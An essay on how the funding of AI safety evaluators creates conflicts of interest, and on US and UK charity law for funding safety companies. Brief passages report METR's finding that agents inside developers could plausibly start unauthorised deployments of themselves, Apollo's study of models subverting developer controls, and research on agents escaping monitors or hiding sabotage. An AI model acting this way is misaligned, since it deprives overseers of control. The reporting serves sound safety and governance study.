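METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows how much a need for access can matter even when no one pays a fee. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The four companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and a good deal of unpublished information. None of them had the right to approve the final report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

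METR let any participating company withdraw without public notice at any point before the company approved the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also redact unpublished material about themselves, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

METR acknowledged that its need for strong working relationships with the companies affected both the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

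In METR's defence, it stands by its conclusions, which were unflattering to the companies. It found that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small unauthorised deployments, though not to make them very hard to stop. METR also says the companies gave it more access and editorial independence than in previous outside evaluations. This is consistent with its central finding being sound. Still, the companies that supplied access affected what METR published, at least at the margins, even though METR is a nonprofit and refused fees.

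### Apollo: paid work and a desk inside OpenAI

Apollo's view of fees is almost the opposite of METR's. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research argues that evaluators deserve fair payment, as in larger and older industries, and says it generally asks for the market value of its work. It will not accept payment that depends on the result. It refuses other grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Apollo allows that other ways of paying may become promising as the field matures.

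This position has some merit. Gujarat's auditors skipped measurements partly because they were paid too little to take them, and an evaluator that charges enough can afford to do the work. Apollo's rules also address the most blatant conflicts of interest, such as a bonus for a clean report. But the client can still hire a more agreeable evaluator next time, which gives evaluators a reason to please the client. Random assignment removed that incentive in Gujarat.

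Apollo Research is building a security tool to monitor frontier AI agents, according to its *About Apollo*, and may also come to want developers as customers for it. An evaluator that hopes to sell a developer such a tool has one more reason not to annoy that developer. Accountants have long had this problem, and Duflo and colleagues note that US law now restricts the other services auditors may offer the firms they audit.

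A larger test of Apollo's independence began in November 2026. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) sets out an agreement for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Outsiders can learn little about any of this by testing finished models, so the potential gain is considerable.

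Apollo plans two public reports, and Mowshowitz quotes the terms that govern them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

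Apollo's main defence is this right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency". Some of those limits soon became public. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users. Disclosing this is much better than publishing a reassuring report that omits the gaps, but the public would still not know whether they can.

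OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors, but argues that it falls well short of that pledge. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting separate commitments it made under an accord with the White House.

The nonprofits in the same programme also work within limits that OpenAI had to agree to. OpenAI intends to let METR set its own priorities in a study of misaligned behaviour, but only for one selected training run and with agreed access and resources. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. If one of the four assessors turns out to have had more freedom than the others, its legal form is unlikely to be the reason.

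### Conflicts that came out late

Two disputes involving nonprofits concerned what outsiders knew and when. One was about Epoch AI's late disclosure of OpenAI's involvement in FrontierMath. In January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that Epoch should have been more open, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Nobody outside the two organisations could check that assurance, though it may well have been true.

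Epoch AI defends such contracts as serving its purpose of improving public understanding of AI. When choosing clients, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it could publish, and it prioritises work it can release. It now commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and any agreement that gives companies access to data. The original FrontierMath contract would presumably not meet this commitment, because it made disclosure depend on OpenAI's permission. The commitment has a practical use because Epoch has continued to work with OpenAI on the benchmark, including an audit of its data in 2026.

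The other dispute concerned a personal shareholding. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and helped found Gray Swan, the security-testing company. In 2024 the Center's political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors. Critics pointed out that Gray Swan might profit from such a law. Hendrycks rejected the accusation, and in July he announced that he was giving up his stake to send a clear signal about his motives. The governor vetoed the bill in September.

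Giving up the shares was a real sacrifice and removed any future gain. It could not show whether the stake had influenced him earlier, and he would have had a stronger answer if he had given it up before his organisation backed the bill. The case also shows that looking at a nonprofit's income is not enough, because the alleged conflict did not depend on who funded the Center.

### Donors are payers too

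A group that avoids fees usually depends on donors, and in AI safety most of that money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient gets most of its own funds from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, puts Coefficient's 2025 giving in this area at $409 million. The amounts listed for all funders add up to about $566 million, so Coefficient's share is 72%.

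That percentage is rough. Manifund warns that some money may be counted twice, as when one fund gives through another, and that many of its figures are best guesses. It has no 2025 figure for the GTR AI Safety Fund or for the Astralis Foundation, which gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months. Coefficient's total includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks that is not limited to AI, but leaves out grants Coefficient has not made public. Still, other reasonable ways of counting give a similar percentage.

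| Way of counting | Coefficient Giving | All funders listed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifund's figures for 2025 | $409M | $566M | 72% |
| The same, with only Coefficient's dedicated AI fund | $324M | $482M | 67% |
| The same as the first row, plus $30M for Astralis | $409M | $596M | 69% |
| Manifund's expected figures for 2026 | $1,000M | $1,852M | 54% |

The last row overstates how much less concentrated giving will become, because Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. A group that Coefficient turned down could apply to a different fund and still be asking for his money. The second-largest expected giver in 2026, at $250 million, is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a nonprofit that relied on its grants would depend on a funder whose wealth rises and falls with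 the value of a frontier developer.

Individual groups can be more dependent on one funder than the field as a whole. Epoch AI lists roughly $50.1 million in donations with stated amounts since 2022, of which Coefficient gave about $47.8 million, or 96%. The list omits donations under $70,000 and client fees. On these figures, though, losing Coefficient would probably hurt Epoch far more than losing OpenAI as a client. METR has a wider range of funders. The supporters it names include foundations, pooled funds, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, but not Coefficient.

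A donor's interests differ from a client's. Coefficient has no model to release and gains nothing commercially from a lenient test. By default it gives away its equity in the AI companies it invests in, so that its policy funding stays independent of any financial interest. But donors have opinions about which dangers matter, and researchers know what those opinions are. This is most likely to affect which questions researchers choose to study. A group might worry about its next grant if its work suggested that the risk its main donor cares about most was small, and so might never start that work.

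A grant can depend on more than the quality of the work. In October 2026, according to Manifund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements, which the fund called objectionable and contrary to its values. A private funder is entitled to do this, and there was no suggestion that a research result was to blame. Nobody seems to have run an experiment like the Gujarat one on donors, so there is much less evidence about how far donors change findings than about how far clients do.

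Multi-year grants for general support reduce the problem, because a donor has less influence over a paper once the money is committed. Having several donors also helps, provided their money comes from different sources.

### What would make the money matter less?

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to enforce. Readers of an evaluation should know who paid for it, who supplied access or free computing, which relevant shares the organisation and its staff hold, and who could remove material before publication. This disclosure would have prevented most of the argument over FrontierMath. But in Gujarat, everyone already knew that the plants paid their auditors. Knowing this led the regulator to treat the audits as useless for enforcement but did not make them more accurate.

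The most important publication right is the right to publish an unfavourable finding without the developer's approval, and METR's 2026 risk report and Apollo's pilot both come close to it. The main gap is in the handling of confidential evidence. A developer that cannot change a conclusion can still make it easy to dismiss by removing the evidence for it. A right to describe what is missing, like the one Apollo negotiated, partly addresses this. A ban on silent withdrawal would also help, since a company could still leave but readers would know that it had. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that access and good reporting may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

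Pooled payment breaks the link between one client and one evaluator. The AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 with several philanthropic partners and more than $10 million, is a similar arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that one round gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. Apollo was among the recipients, although its rules bar separate grants from companies it evaluates. The pool makes this grant easier to defend, because no single developer decided to pay Apollo.

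Who runs the pool matters as much as who pays into it. The AI Safety Fund was first managed by an outside body, the Meridian Institute. After the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, took over. Developers now oversee money meant to keep evaluators independent of them. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million from developers, philanthropies and others, is probably a better model because a government body runs it. But both funds mainly support research projects rather than the confidential pre-release tests where the conflict of interest is greatest. A pool for those tests would need a fixed fee high enough to pay for thorough work, as in Gujarat.

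Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms that could do much the same job, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model for scheming, and they are good at different things. OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a separate subject, which makes sense scientifically but leaves the choice of assessor with OpenAI. For routine tests that several groups can run, a regulator or an independent pool could instead choose the evaluator by lot. Rechecking would need less capacity, since a second evaluator could repeat only a random fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. If neither the developer nor the first evaluator knew in advance which fifth, an evaluator would have much less to gain from a reputation for leniency.

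## What may a charitable funder legally pay a company for?

Under US charity law, a foundation can make a grant to a company, buy research from it, lend it money or buy its shares. The money has to serve a charitable purpose, which includes scientific and educational purposes, and the foundation has to be able to prove it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reg. 53.4944-3 Exception for Program-Related Investments* treats a purpose as charitable "whether or not carried out by" a charity. Apollo Research and Luthien therefore did not make themselves ineligible for foundation money by becoming companies.

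The amount of proof the law requires depends on the type of funder. Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person, family or company, face the strictest rules. Congress wrote most of these rules in 1969, and violations can trigger special taxes on the foundation, on managers who knowingly break the rules and sometimes on insiders who benefit. Public charities have much more freedom, and donor-advised funds fall between the two.

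### Grants and expenditure responsibility

A private foundation can make a grant to a public charity with little paperwork. If it makes one to a company, section 4945 of the tax code requires expenditure responsibility, a set of checks and reports that the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes in detail. For a grant to an AI safety company, the steps are these:

1. The foundation looks into the company's history, its managers and anything it already knows about how they work. The inquiry can be short, but it has to be enough to assure a reasonable person that the company will use the money properly.
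2. An officer of the company signs an agreement. The company promises to repay whatever it does not spend on the grant's purpose, to report every year and to let the foundation see its books. It also promises not to spend the grant on lobbying, elections or anything that isn't charitable.
3. The company keeps the money in a separate fund for charitable purposes until it has spent all of it, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) requires.
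4. Each year the company reports what it spent, whether it kept to the terms and how far the work has got.
5. The foundation reports the grant to the IRS on its annual return, including any misuse it knows about. These returns are public, so a foundation cannot fund a company this way in secret.

These steps are simple, but a foundation that forgets one can lose a lot of money. In one case the IRS describes, a foundation left a grant off its annual return and added it in an amended return after the deadline. The IRS treated the grant as taxable. In another case, a trust had paper records of its grants, but they lacked the promises that the regulations require, and the Tax Court upheld the tax.

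The foundation is better protected against dishonesty by the company. If the company diverts the money, the foundation can still meet its obligations by taking reasonable steps to recover it and suspending further payments.

The ban on lobbying covers only the grant money. A company can lobby for an AI safety law with its sales revenue, though it would need accounts that show where the money came from.

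A payment for goods or services is usually not a grant, so expenditure responsibility does not apply when a foundation hires a company to advise it on which AI risks to study. The line between a purchase and a grant is vague. The *Expenditure Responsibility Primer* (2010), by Adler & Colvin, a law firm that specialises in charities, describes the regulation's account of a grant as "more descriptive than definitional". Calling a grant a contract does not avoid expenditure responsibility if the foundation gets nothing for its own work and the company keeps everything it makes. Even a genuine purchase has to serve the foundation's charitable purposes at a reasonable price.

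### Loans and shares: the three tests

A foundation normally invests its endowment to earn money for later grants. Section 4944 taxes "jeopardising investments", which are so imprudent that they put the foundation's charitable work at risk. The test is whether the managers used ordinary business care given what they knew at the time, so a later loss is not evidence against them.

Shares in a young AI safety company could be hard to defend on financial grounds alone. The law offers another way to buy them, the program-related investment or PRI, which is exempt from this tax. Adler & Colvin explain that the law treats a PRI more like a grant than an investment, so the foundation may make one without regard to any return. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4944(c)*, it has to pass three tests:

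- Its primary purpose is charitable. It must significantly further the foundation's charitable activities, and the foundation would not have made it otherwise.
- Making money, through income or a rising share price, is not a significant purpose.
- Influencing legislation or elections is not a purpose at all.

A foundation can make a profit and still pass the second test, which depends on why it invested. One relevant sign is whether investors interested only in profit would probably have accepted the same terms. A foundation that buys ordinary shares and spends the dividends on charity fails the first test, because the charitable work comes from the dividends, not from the company's activities.

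The nine examples that the Treasury added in the Federal Register (2016) are a good guide to what a foundation could do in AI safety, although none of them is about AI. In the closest one, a drug company knows how to develop a vaccine against a disease that mostly affects poor people in developing countries, but neither it nor its competitors will do so because the likely return is too low. A foundation buys shares in a new subsidiary that will develop the vaccine. The subsidiary must sell it to poor people at a price they can afford, but may charge others the market rate. It must also publish substantially all the useful results as soon as it can without endangering its patents. On these terms, the share purchase is a program-related investment (PRI).

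In another example, a recycling business in a developing country has sold shares to a few investors who care about the environment, but it cannot raise the rest of the money it needs because the expected return is too low for the risk. A foundation can buy shares on the same terms as those investors, even though the shares could become very profitable.

Under the same rules, a company's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't affect whether an investment in it qualifies as a program-related investment (PRI). The foundation does not need an IRS ruling in advance. It need not sell once the company becomes profitable, but an exit condition tied to the charitable purpose and agreed at the start is useful evidence of its motives. Buying into a limited liability company taxed as a partnership is harder than buying shares in a corporation, because tax law treats the company's activities as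 the foundation's own.

A foundation that makes a PRI in a company must still exercise expenditure responsibility, under an agreement adapted to an investment. The company promises to use the money only for the purpose of the PRI and to repay anything it spends on something else. If the foundation bought shares, the company has to repay only what company law allows it to return to shareholders. If the company later gives up the charitable work, the foundation may recover little, since the money will often have been spent.

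A PRI also counts towards the minimum a foundation must pay out each year (IRS, *Qualifying distributions*). *Private Foundation* (Chen and O'Rourke, 2026) puts that minimum at 5% of the average value of the foundation's investments, so a foundation with $100 million invested must pay out about $5 million. A $2 million PRI would cover 40% of that requirement, as would a grant of the same size, whereas an ordinary investment would cover none.

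When the money comes back, the foundation must add the amount it earlier counted toward its payout to the payout required for that year (Roady 2006). Suppose it bought shares for $2 million and sells them for $3 million. It must then pay out an extra $2 million for charity, and can keep the other $1 million in its endowment. The main advantage of a successful PRI over a grant is that the same money funds charitable work twice.

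### Insiders and large shareholdings

Section 4941 prohibits most dealings between a private foundation and its insiders, whom the law calls disqualified persons. These include its managers, its large donors, their families, and any company in which such people own more than 35% of the voting shares.

The IRS's list of forbidden dealings includes selling, leasing, lending and transferring the foundation's assets for an insider's benefit. These dealings are forbidden whether the foundation gains or loses, as the Civic Research Institute points out.

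This matters in AI safety because some donors also invest in AI start-ups. If the donor behind a foundation owns 40% of a company that makes monitoring tools, the foundation cannot buy its shares, even at a discount. If the donor owns 10%, the company is not an insider, but the foundation must still make sure that it is not mainly rescuing the donor's own investment.

Section 4943 limits how much of a business a foundation can own. The IRS says it was meant to stop people from keeping control of a business by transferring much of it to a foundation they had set up. The foundation and its insiders together may normally hold up to 20% of a company's voting shares. According to the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*, the limit rises to 35% if outsiders really control the company, as the founders of a young start-up often do. A foundation may also hold up to 2% of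 a company regardless of how much its insiders own.

The Code of Federal Regulations exempts PRIs from these limits. A foundation could therefore own most or all of a safety company if the investment passed the three tests. If the investment later failed a test, the limits would apply, though the foundation would normally have five years to sell the excess.

These taxes can exceed the original payment. The table shows what a $2 million mistake could cost, using rates from the tax code and the IRS's *Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*, *Taxes on self-dealing* and *Taxes on excess business holdings*.

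| Mistake | First tax | Further tax if nobody corrects it | Tax on managers who knowingly took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant to a company without expenditure responsibility, or for a purpose that isn't charitable (4945) | 20%, or $400,000 | 100%, or $2 million | 5%, up to $10,000; then 50%, up to $20,000 |
| A jeopardising investment (4944) | 10% a year, or $200,000 | 25%, or $500,000 | 10% a year, up to $10,000; then 5%, up to $20,000 |
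| A deal with an insider (4941) | 10% a year, or $200,000, which the insider pays | 200%, or $4 million, which the insider pays | 5% a year, up to $20,000; then 50%, up to $20,000 |
| Too large a shareholding (4943) | 10% a year of the excess | 200% of the excess | None |

The larger taxes on managers apply to those who refuse to help correct an improper grant. A manager who relied on a lawyer's reasoned written opinion does not owe the first tax on such a grant, which is one reason foundations pay for these opinions. The legal fees are a larger share of a small grant, so a foundation that would readily pay a $10,000 legal bill on a $2 million grant may well decide that a $30,000 grant to a company isn't worth the trouble.

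### Public charities and donor-advised funds

The statutory rules on expenditure responsibility, PRIs and yearly payout do not apply to public charities, but they must still spend their money in ways that preserve their tax exemption. Under a 1968 IRS ruling, a charity can give money to an organisation that isn't a charity if it keeps control and discretion over the money and has records showing that the recipient used it for charitable purposes. The IRS applies this ruling to grants that fall outside the expenditure responsibility rules.

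Control and discretion over a grant to a company means that the charity's board chooses the project, writes the project's purpose into the agreement and can stop paying if the company does something else. The charity could follow the five steps that a private foundation takes, but it would not owe a 20% tax if it missed one.

A charity cannot let a donor decide which company it funds. If a donor gives a charity $2 million on the condition that it pass all the money to a particular company, the donor has in substance given the money to the company and may lose the tax deduction. A fiscal sponsor or regranting platform avoids this problem by treating the donor's wishes as advice that it can refuse.

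A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in and later recommends where the money should go, but the charity legally owns it. Section 4966 allows payments from such a fund to a company only if they have a charitable purpose and the charity exercises expenditure responsibility. Otherwise the charity owes a 20% tax on the payment, and a manager who knowingly agreed to it owes 5%, up to $10,000. The fund cannot make grants to individuals, so a researcher who has not set up a company or found a sponsor cannot receive one.

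The rules on insiders are stricter too. If a donor-advised fund makes a grant or loan to its donor, the donor's family or a company in which they own more than 35%, the whole amount counts as an improper benefit, and the recipient owes an initial tax of 25% on it. The limits on business holdings also apply to these funds.

Under the Treasury's proposed rules (Federal Register, 2023), an investment would generally not count as a distribution, so a fund could buy shares in a safety company without exercising expenditure responsibility. An interest-free loan would count, because the fund has no prospect of income from it. Payment for goods or services would also count, so a research contract would need the same checks as a grant.

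The proposal would also let the IRS treat two payments as one if a donor arranged for a fund to pay a charity that then passed the money to someone the fund couldn't pay directly. The Council on Foundations' *Taxes on Taxable Distributions from Donor Advised Funds under Section 4966* reported in May 2026 that the rules were still not final. Until they are, a charity might reasonably exercise expenditure responsibility even where the proposal would not require it.

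### When does a company's research benefit the public?

The private benefit doctrine also limits what all these funders can pay for. It requires that any benefit to private parties be incidental, and lawyers usually ask whether the benefit is an unavoidable by-product of the charitable work and small compared with the public benefit. Almost any grant to a company helps its shareholders a little, and most of the Treasury's PRI examples involve some private benefit.

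In a 1965 ruling, *Rev. Rul. 65-1*, the IRS refused a tax exemption to an organisation that made grants to develop a new farm machine and could restrict the patent licences to manufacturers it selected. The IRS held that the work mainly benefited those manufacturers and that any benefit to the public was indirect.

The vaccine company in the Treasury's example also keeps its patents and makes money from customers who can afford the market price. But it takes on work that no company would otherwise do, and it accepts duties to the people the foundation wants to help. A funder of AI safety companies can negotiate for both of these terms. Paying a company to add a feature that its customers already want looks much more like the farm machinery example.

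Most funders would describe AI safety research as scientific, and a charity's scientific research must be in the public interest. A charity can meet this condition by publishing the results, doing the research for a government, or making the results, including any patents, available to everyone on equal terms. The condition applies to charities that do research themselves, but a foundation that pays a company for research has good reason to follow it, because the foundation must show that its money served a scientific purpose.

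A company can delay publication for a while. The Nonprofit Law Blog's *Starting a Nonprofit* explains that research probably fails the condition if the organisation withholds the results entirely or delays them for longer than it reasonably needs to secure ownership rights. The IRS drew this line in a 1976 ruling on research commissioned by a business. According to Quimbee's *Revenue Ruling 76-296*, the business could delay publication to protect its patents, and also for commercial reasons unrelated to patents. The IRS accepted delays for patent protection but treated research held back for much longer as unrelated business.

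A funder has a weak case for calling a safety company's work scientific research in the public interest if the company keeps its detection method secret to stay ahead of competitors. Selling the method is much less of a problem. The company could publish how the method works and how often it fails, then charge businesses for a well-supported version. It could also patent the method before publishing.

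Safety research raises a harder problem when publication would be dangerous. A detailed account of how AI agents can escape a monitor, for example, would help people who want them to escape. The tax rule has no exception for dangerous results, and no published IRS ruling seems to address them. One solution is to publish the findings and withhold the working attacks. Another is to offer the full results on equal terms to any qualified researcher or developer who can keep them secure. This is arguably close to making them available without discrimination, but a funder relying on it should get legal advice.

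A funder can also rely on a different charitable purpose. When a commenter asked the Treasury to remove the publication requirement from its vaccine example, the Treasury kept it but added that other investments could qualify without every feature of that example. A foundation might argue that a monitoring tool protects the public directly, as the vaccine does, and that publication matters less. This argument is plausible if hospitals or public services can get the tool cheaply, but much weaker if only the largest AI developers can buy it.

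### A $2 million example

Suppose a private foundation with an endowment of $100 million wants to give $2 million to a PBC that sells businesses tools for monitoring AI agents. The company's founders control it, and nobody connected with the foundation owns shares. Investors value it at $8 million before any new money, so $2 million would buy a 20% stake (2 ÷ 10). The company would also like to build an open collection of tests showing how AI agents hide sabotage. Competitors could use the tests too.

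| | Restricted grant | Research contract | PRI in shares | Ordinary investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Expenditure responsibility, including a separate fund and yearly reports | A specification of the work and evidence that the price is fair | Expenditure responsibility, share documents and a record of how the PRI passes the three tests | Normal financial checks and a record of why the purchase is prudent |
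| Ownership | No shares; the company usually keeps what it builds | No shares; the contract decides who owns the results | 20% of the company | 20% of the company, within the limits on business holdings |
| Publication | The foundation can require it, and should if the purpose is scientific | The foundation can own the results and publish them itself | A side agreement can require it | Only what the foundation can negotiate as a shareholder |
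| Counts towards the yearly payout? | Yes | Yes, if the work serves the foundation's charitable purposes | Yes, until the money comes back | No |
| Main legal risk | The company spends the money on its commercial product | The IRS regards the contract as a grant | Profit-seeking investors would have accepted the same terms | The purchase is imprudent, or the holding becomes too large |
| Main practical risk | The work stops when the grant runs out | The study is narrow and the company learns little from it | The company fails or drops the charitable work | The company drifts, and the foundation has no special right to stop it |

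A restricted grant is the most natural way to fund the open collection of tests. The budget can include a fair share of rent and management time, but not the cost of improving the commercial product. The company's engineers will learn things that improve their own product, but that private benefit is probably incidental if competitors get the tests on the same day. The company would normally have to count the grant as income, although its research costs should offset most or all of the tax.

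The contract suits a foundation that wants an answer to a particular question, such as how often current monitoring tools miss deliberate sabotage. The company can earn a reasonable profit on it. But the company should not do the research if its own product is among those tested, even under a good contract.

A PRI is the best choice if the company needs money to grow and commercial investors have turned it down. The foundation should keep evidence of those refusals. It could ask for terms like the vaccine example's, with the tests open to everyone and the product free or cheap for universities and charities, while other customers pay full price. If the company later became worth $100 million without issuing more shares, the foundation's stake would be worth $20 million, and the investment could still be a PRI.

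Many AI safety companies will not meet that condition, because investors are eager to buy shares in AI start-ups. The foundation could instead make an ordinary investment. Risking $2 million is easier to defend as prudent if it is 2% of the endowment rather than 40%. Under a 2015 IRS notice, managers may also consider the foundation's mission and need not seek the highest possible return. But if other investors would have supplied the same $2 million, the foundation's money does little for safety unless it also buys influence over the company's behavior. A grant for the open tests would probably do more good, because commercial investors have little reason to pay for work that also helps competitors.

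The foundation can combine these methods. It might make a $500,000 grant for the tests and buy $1.5 million of shares as a PRI, with separate agreements and accounts. The separation makes it easier to show that the grant was spent on the tests, and the foundation keeps its claim to the tests if the shares become worthless.

### England and Wales

Charity law in England and Wales reaches similar results with fewer numerical rules. It does not divide charities into private foundations and public charities, and it has no 5% payout requirement or special taxes like those in the table above. Trustees must apply the charity's money to its purposes, and a court can make them repay money they misapply.

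A charity can fund a company, including a community interest company, a British form of company with a public purpose and limits on distributing its assets. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities, advises trustees to restrict such a grant to activities that further the charity's own purposes. They should not give an unrestricted grant, because a company can spend money on things that a charity cannot. The grant can cover overheads, but only the share that supports the charitable work, and any private benefit has to be incidental. The trustees should check the company before making the grant, put the terms in writing and monitor the spending.

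A charity's own purposes can be narrower than what the law regards as charitable, so a charity set up to relieve poverty in Leeds cannot pay for AI safety research just because science is a charitable purpose. For a charity that advances education or science, research normally has to be on a useful subject, and the charity has to intend to make the useful results public, so a company's secret research is a problem here too.

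In 2016, Parliament amended the Charities Act 2011 to give most charities a power to make "social investments". A charity makes a social investment both to further its purposes directly and to achieve a financial return. The charity need only expect to end up better off financially than if it had spent all the money, so a loan that it expects to get only partly back can qualify.

Trustees must consider whether they need advice, satisfy themselves that the investment is in the charity's interests given the benefit they expect from it, and review it from time to time. These rules are more flexible than those for the American PRI, because trustees can openly seek a profit as well as a social benefit. A British charity could therefore buy shares in a safety company alongside commercial investors without showing that profit was not a significant motive. It could still lose tax relief on money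 that the tax authority regards as spent or invested for non-charitable purposes.

### Payers outside charity law

An individual can give money to a company or buy its shares without meeting any of these conditions, but gets no tax deduction. In the United States, the law may also treat a large gift to a company as a gift to its shareholders, which can have unwelcome tax consequences. Someone who wants to support a safety company will usually do better to buy shares or pay for a defined piece of work than to make a gift.

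Some wealthy donors do their philanthropy through a limited liability company, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did when they started the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015. Such a company can make grants, invest for profit and lobby. Unlike a foundation, it does not have to publish an annual return. It can put money into a safety start-up within days. Its owners get no tax deduction for funding it, though they can get one when it gives to a charity. They can change its purpose whenever they like, since its assets are not charitable assets.

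Once a donor has put money into a foundation, the foundation rules still apply to it even if it is moved to a limited liability company. A donor who expects to support both charities and companies may therefore want to keep some money outside the foundation from the start.

Governments can pay companies under their own rules on procurement, grants and subsidies. In the UK, a grant to a company may count as a subsidy under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, but a contract at a market price normally does not. Governments are also the most convenient funders of safety tests whose results would be unsafe to publish. A company needs no charitable purpose to do this work. A US nonprofit can do it too, because scientific research for a federal or state body counts as being in the public interest even if the results stay secret.

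## How do AI safety funders support companies in practice?

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, welcomed applicants from industry in an open call reproduced by the grants directory Granted AI. It was open to restricted grants for projects within for-profit companies, but expected them to be "somewhat rare, for logistical reasons".

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found new AI safety organisations. It offers $200,000 to $2 million for testing an idea, $2 million to $20 million for launching an organisation, and $20 million to more than $200 million for expanding one. Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that companies can apply, but their work must have a charitable purpose that fits Coefficient's mission. They should also be public benefit corporations (PBCs), since Coefficient does not expect to fund other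 kinds of company. Coefficient warns that funding a company adds "a bit of additional complexity and time". If a good company isn't a fit, Coefficient can refer it, with the founders' consent, to investors who care about safety.

The PBC condition is easy to meet and offers little protection by itself, because shareholders can vote to drop the status later. The charitable purpose matters more, if the funding agreement spells it out. Founders can also delay choosing a legal form. Coefficient will give its smallest awards to people who have not yet set up an organisation, and asks for a legal entity or a fiscal sponsor only at the next stage.

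Coefficient Giving still aims Tailwind mainly at people who would start a nonprofit. *Project Tailwind* calls for "philanthropic founders" who will pursue social good that markets don't provide. Two of the largest recent awards Coefficient has described went to established nonprofits. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Coefficient expected to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and training in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025.

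### What a grant leaves the donor with

A grant gives the funder no shares, so the funder makes no money if the grantee later becomes valuable. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was a nonprofit and had no shares to sell. Open Philanthropy mainly hoped to gain influence, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, took a seat on OpenAI's board.

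OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and Karnofsky left the board in 2021. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the nonprofit received a large stake in the new company, but its past donors received nothing. Open Philanthropy had no shares, no vote and no claim on the nonprofit's stake. The first investors in the 2019 subsidiary could earn up to 100 times their money, so a $30 million investment could have returned as much as $3 billion.

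The nonprofit's assets have to stay in charitable use, so Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI was not lost. Manifund estimates that the OpenAI Foundation will give more than eight times that amount to AI safety in 2026. But the Foundation's board decides where that money goes, and the grant was only a small part of what made OpenAI valuable.

The board seat was the most useful thing Open Philanthropy got, because it carried a vote while OpenAI was deciding on its legal form, but it lasted only as long as Karnofsky stayed. A donor who wants more lasting protection has to negotiate for it before paying. The agreement could require the grantee to return unspent money if it moves the work into a company, or to offer shares in that company to a charity. Now that Apollo Research and Luthien have both become companies, funders of young nonprofits have good reason to ask for such terms, though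 a lawyer would need to check that they don't endanger the grantee's tax exemption.

### Shares that go to a malaria charity

An investment gives the funder a stake from the start, but also a financial interest in the company. To address this, Coefficient Giving announced on 22 October 2026 that any shares resulting from its investments in AI and biosecurity companies, including rights to future shares, will normally go straight to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets.

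When Coefficient recommends an investment, the company gets the money and the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) gets the shares. AMF spends the proceeds on mosquito nets once it can sell the shares, which may take years. AMF's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that some of the most important safety work happens at companies, and that investing returns part of the value to philanthropy. Giving the shares away keeps Coefficient's work on AI policy "credibly independent". By default, neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, keeps a stake.

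According to Manifund, the malaria charity reports that Coefficient expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars this way before the end of 2027, although grants will remain its main method.

The new policy removes a serious conflict of interest. Suppose Coefficient owned a fifth of a company that tests AI models and also paid for research recommending that the law require such tests. The law would make Coefficient richer, and opponents would say so, as they did when Dan Hendrycks held shares in Gray Swan. Under the new policy, Coefficient would gain nothing financially from the law. If a private foundation supplies the money, giving away the shares should also help the foundation show that profit was not a significant purpose of the investment.

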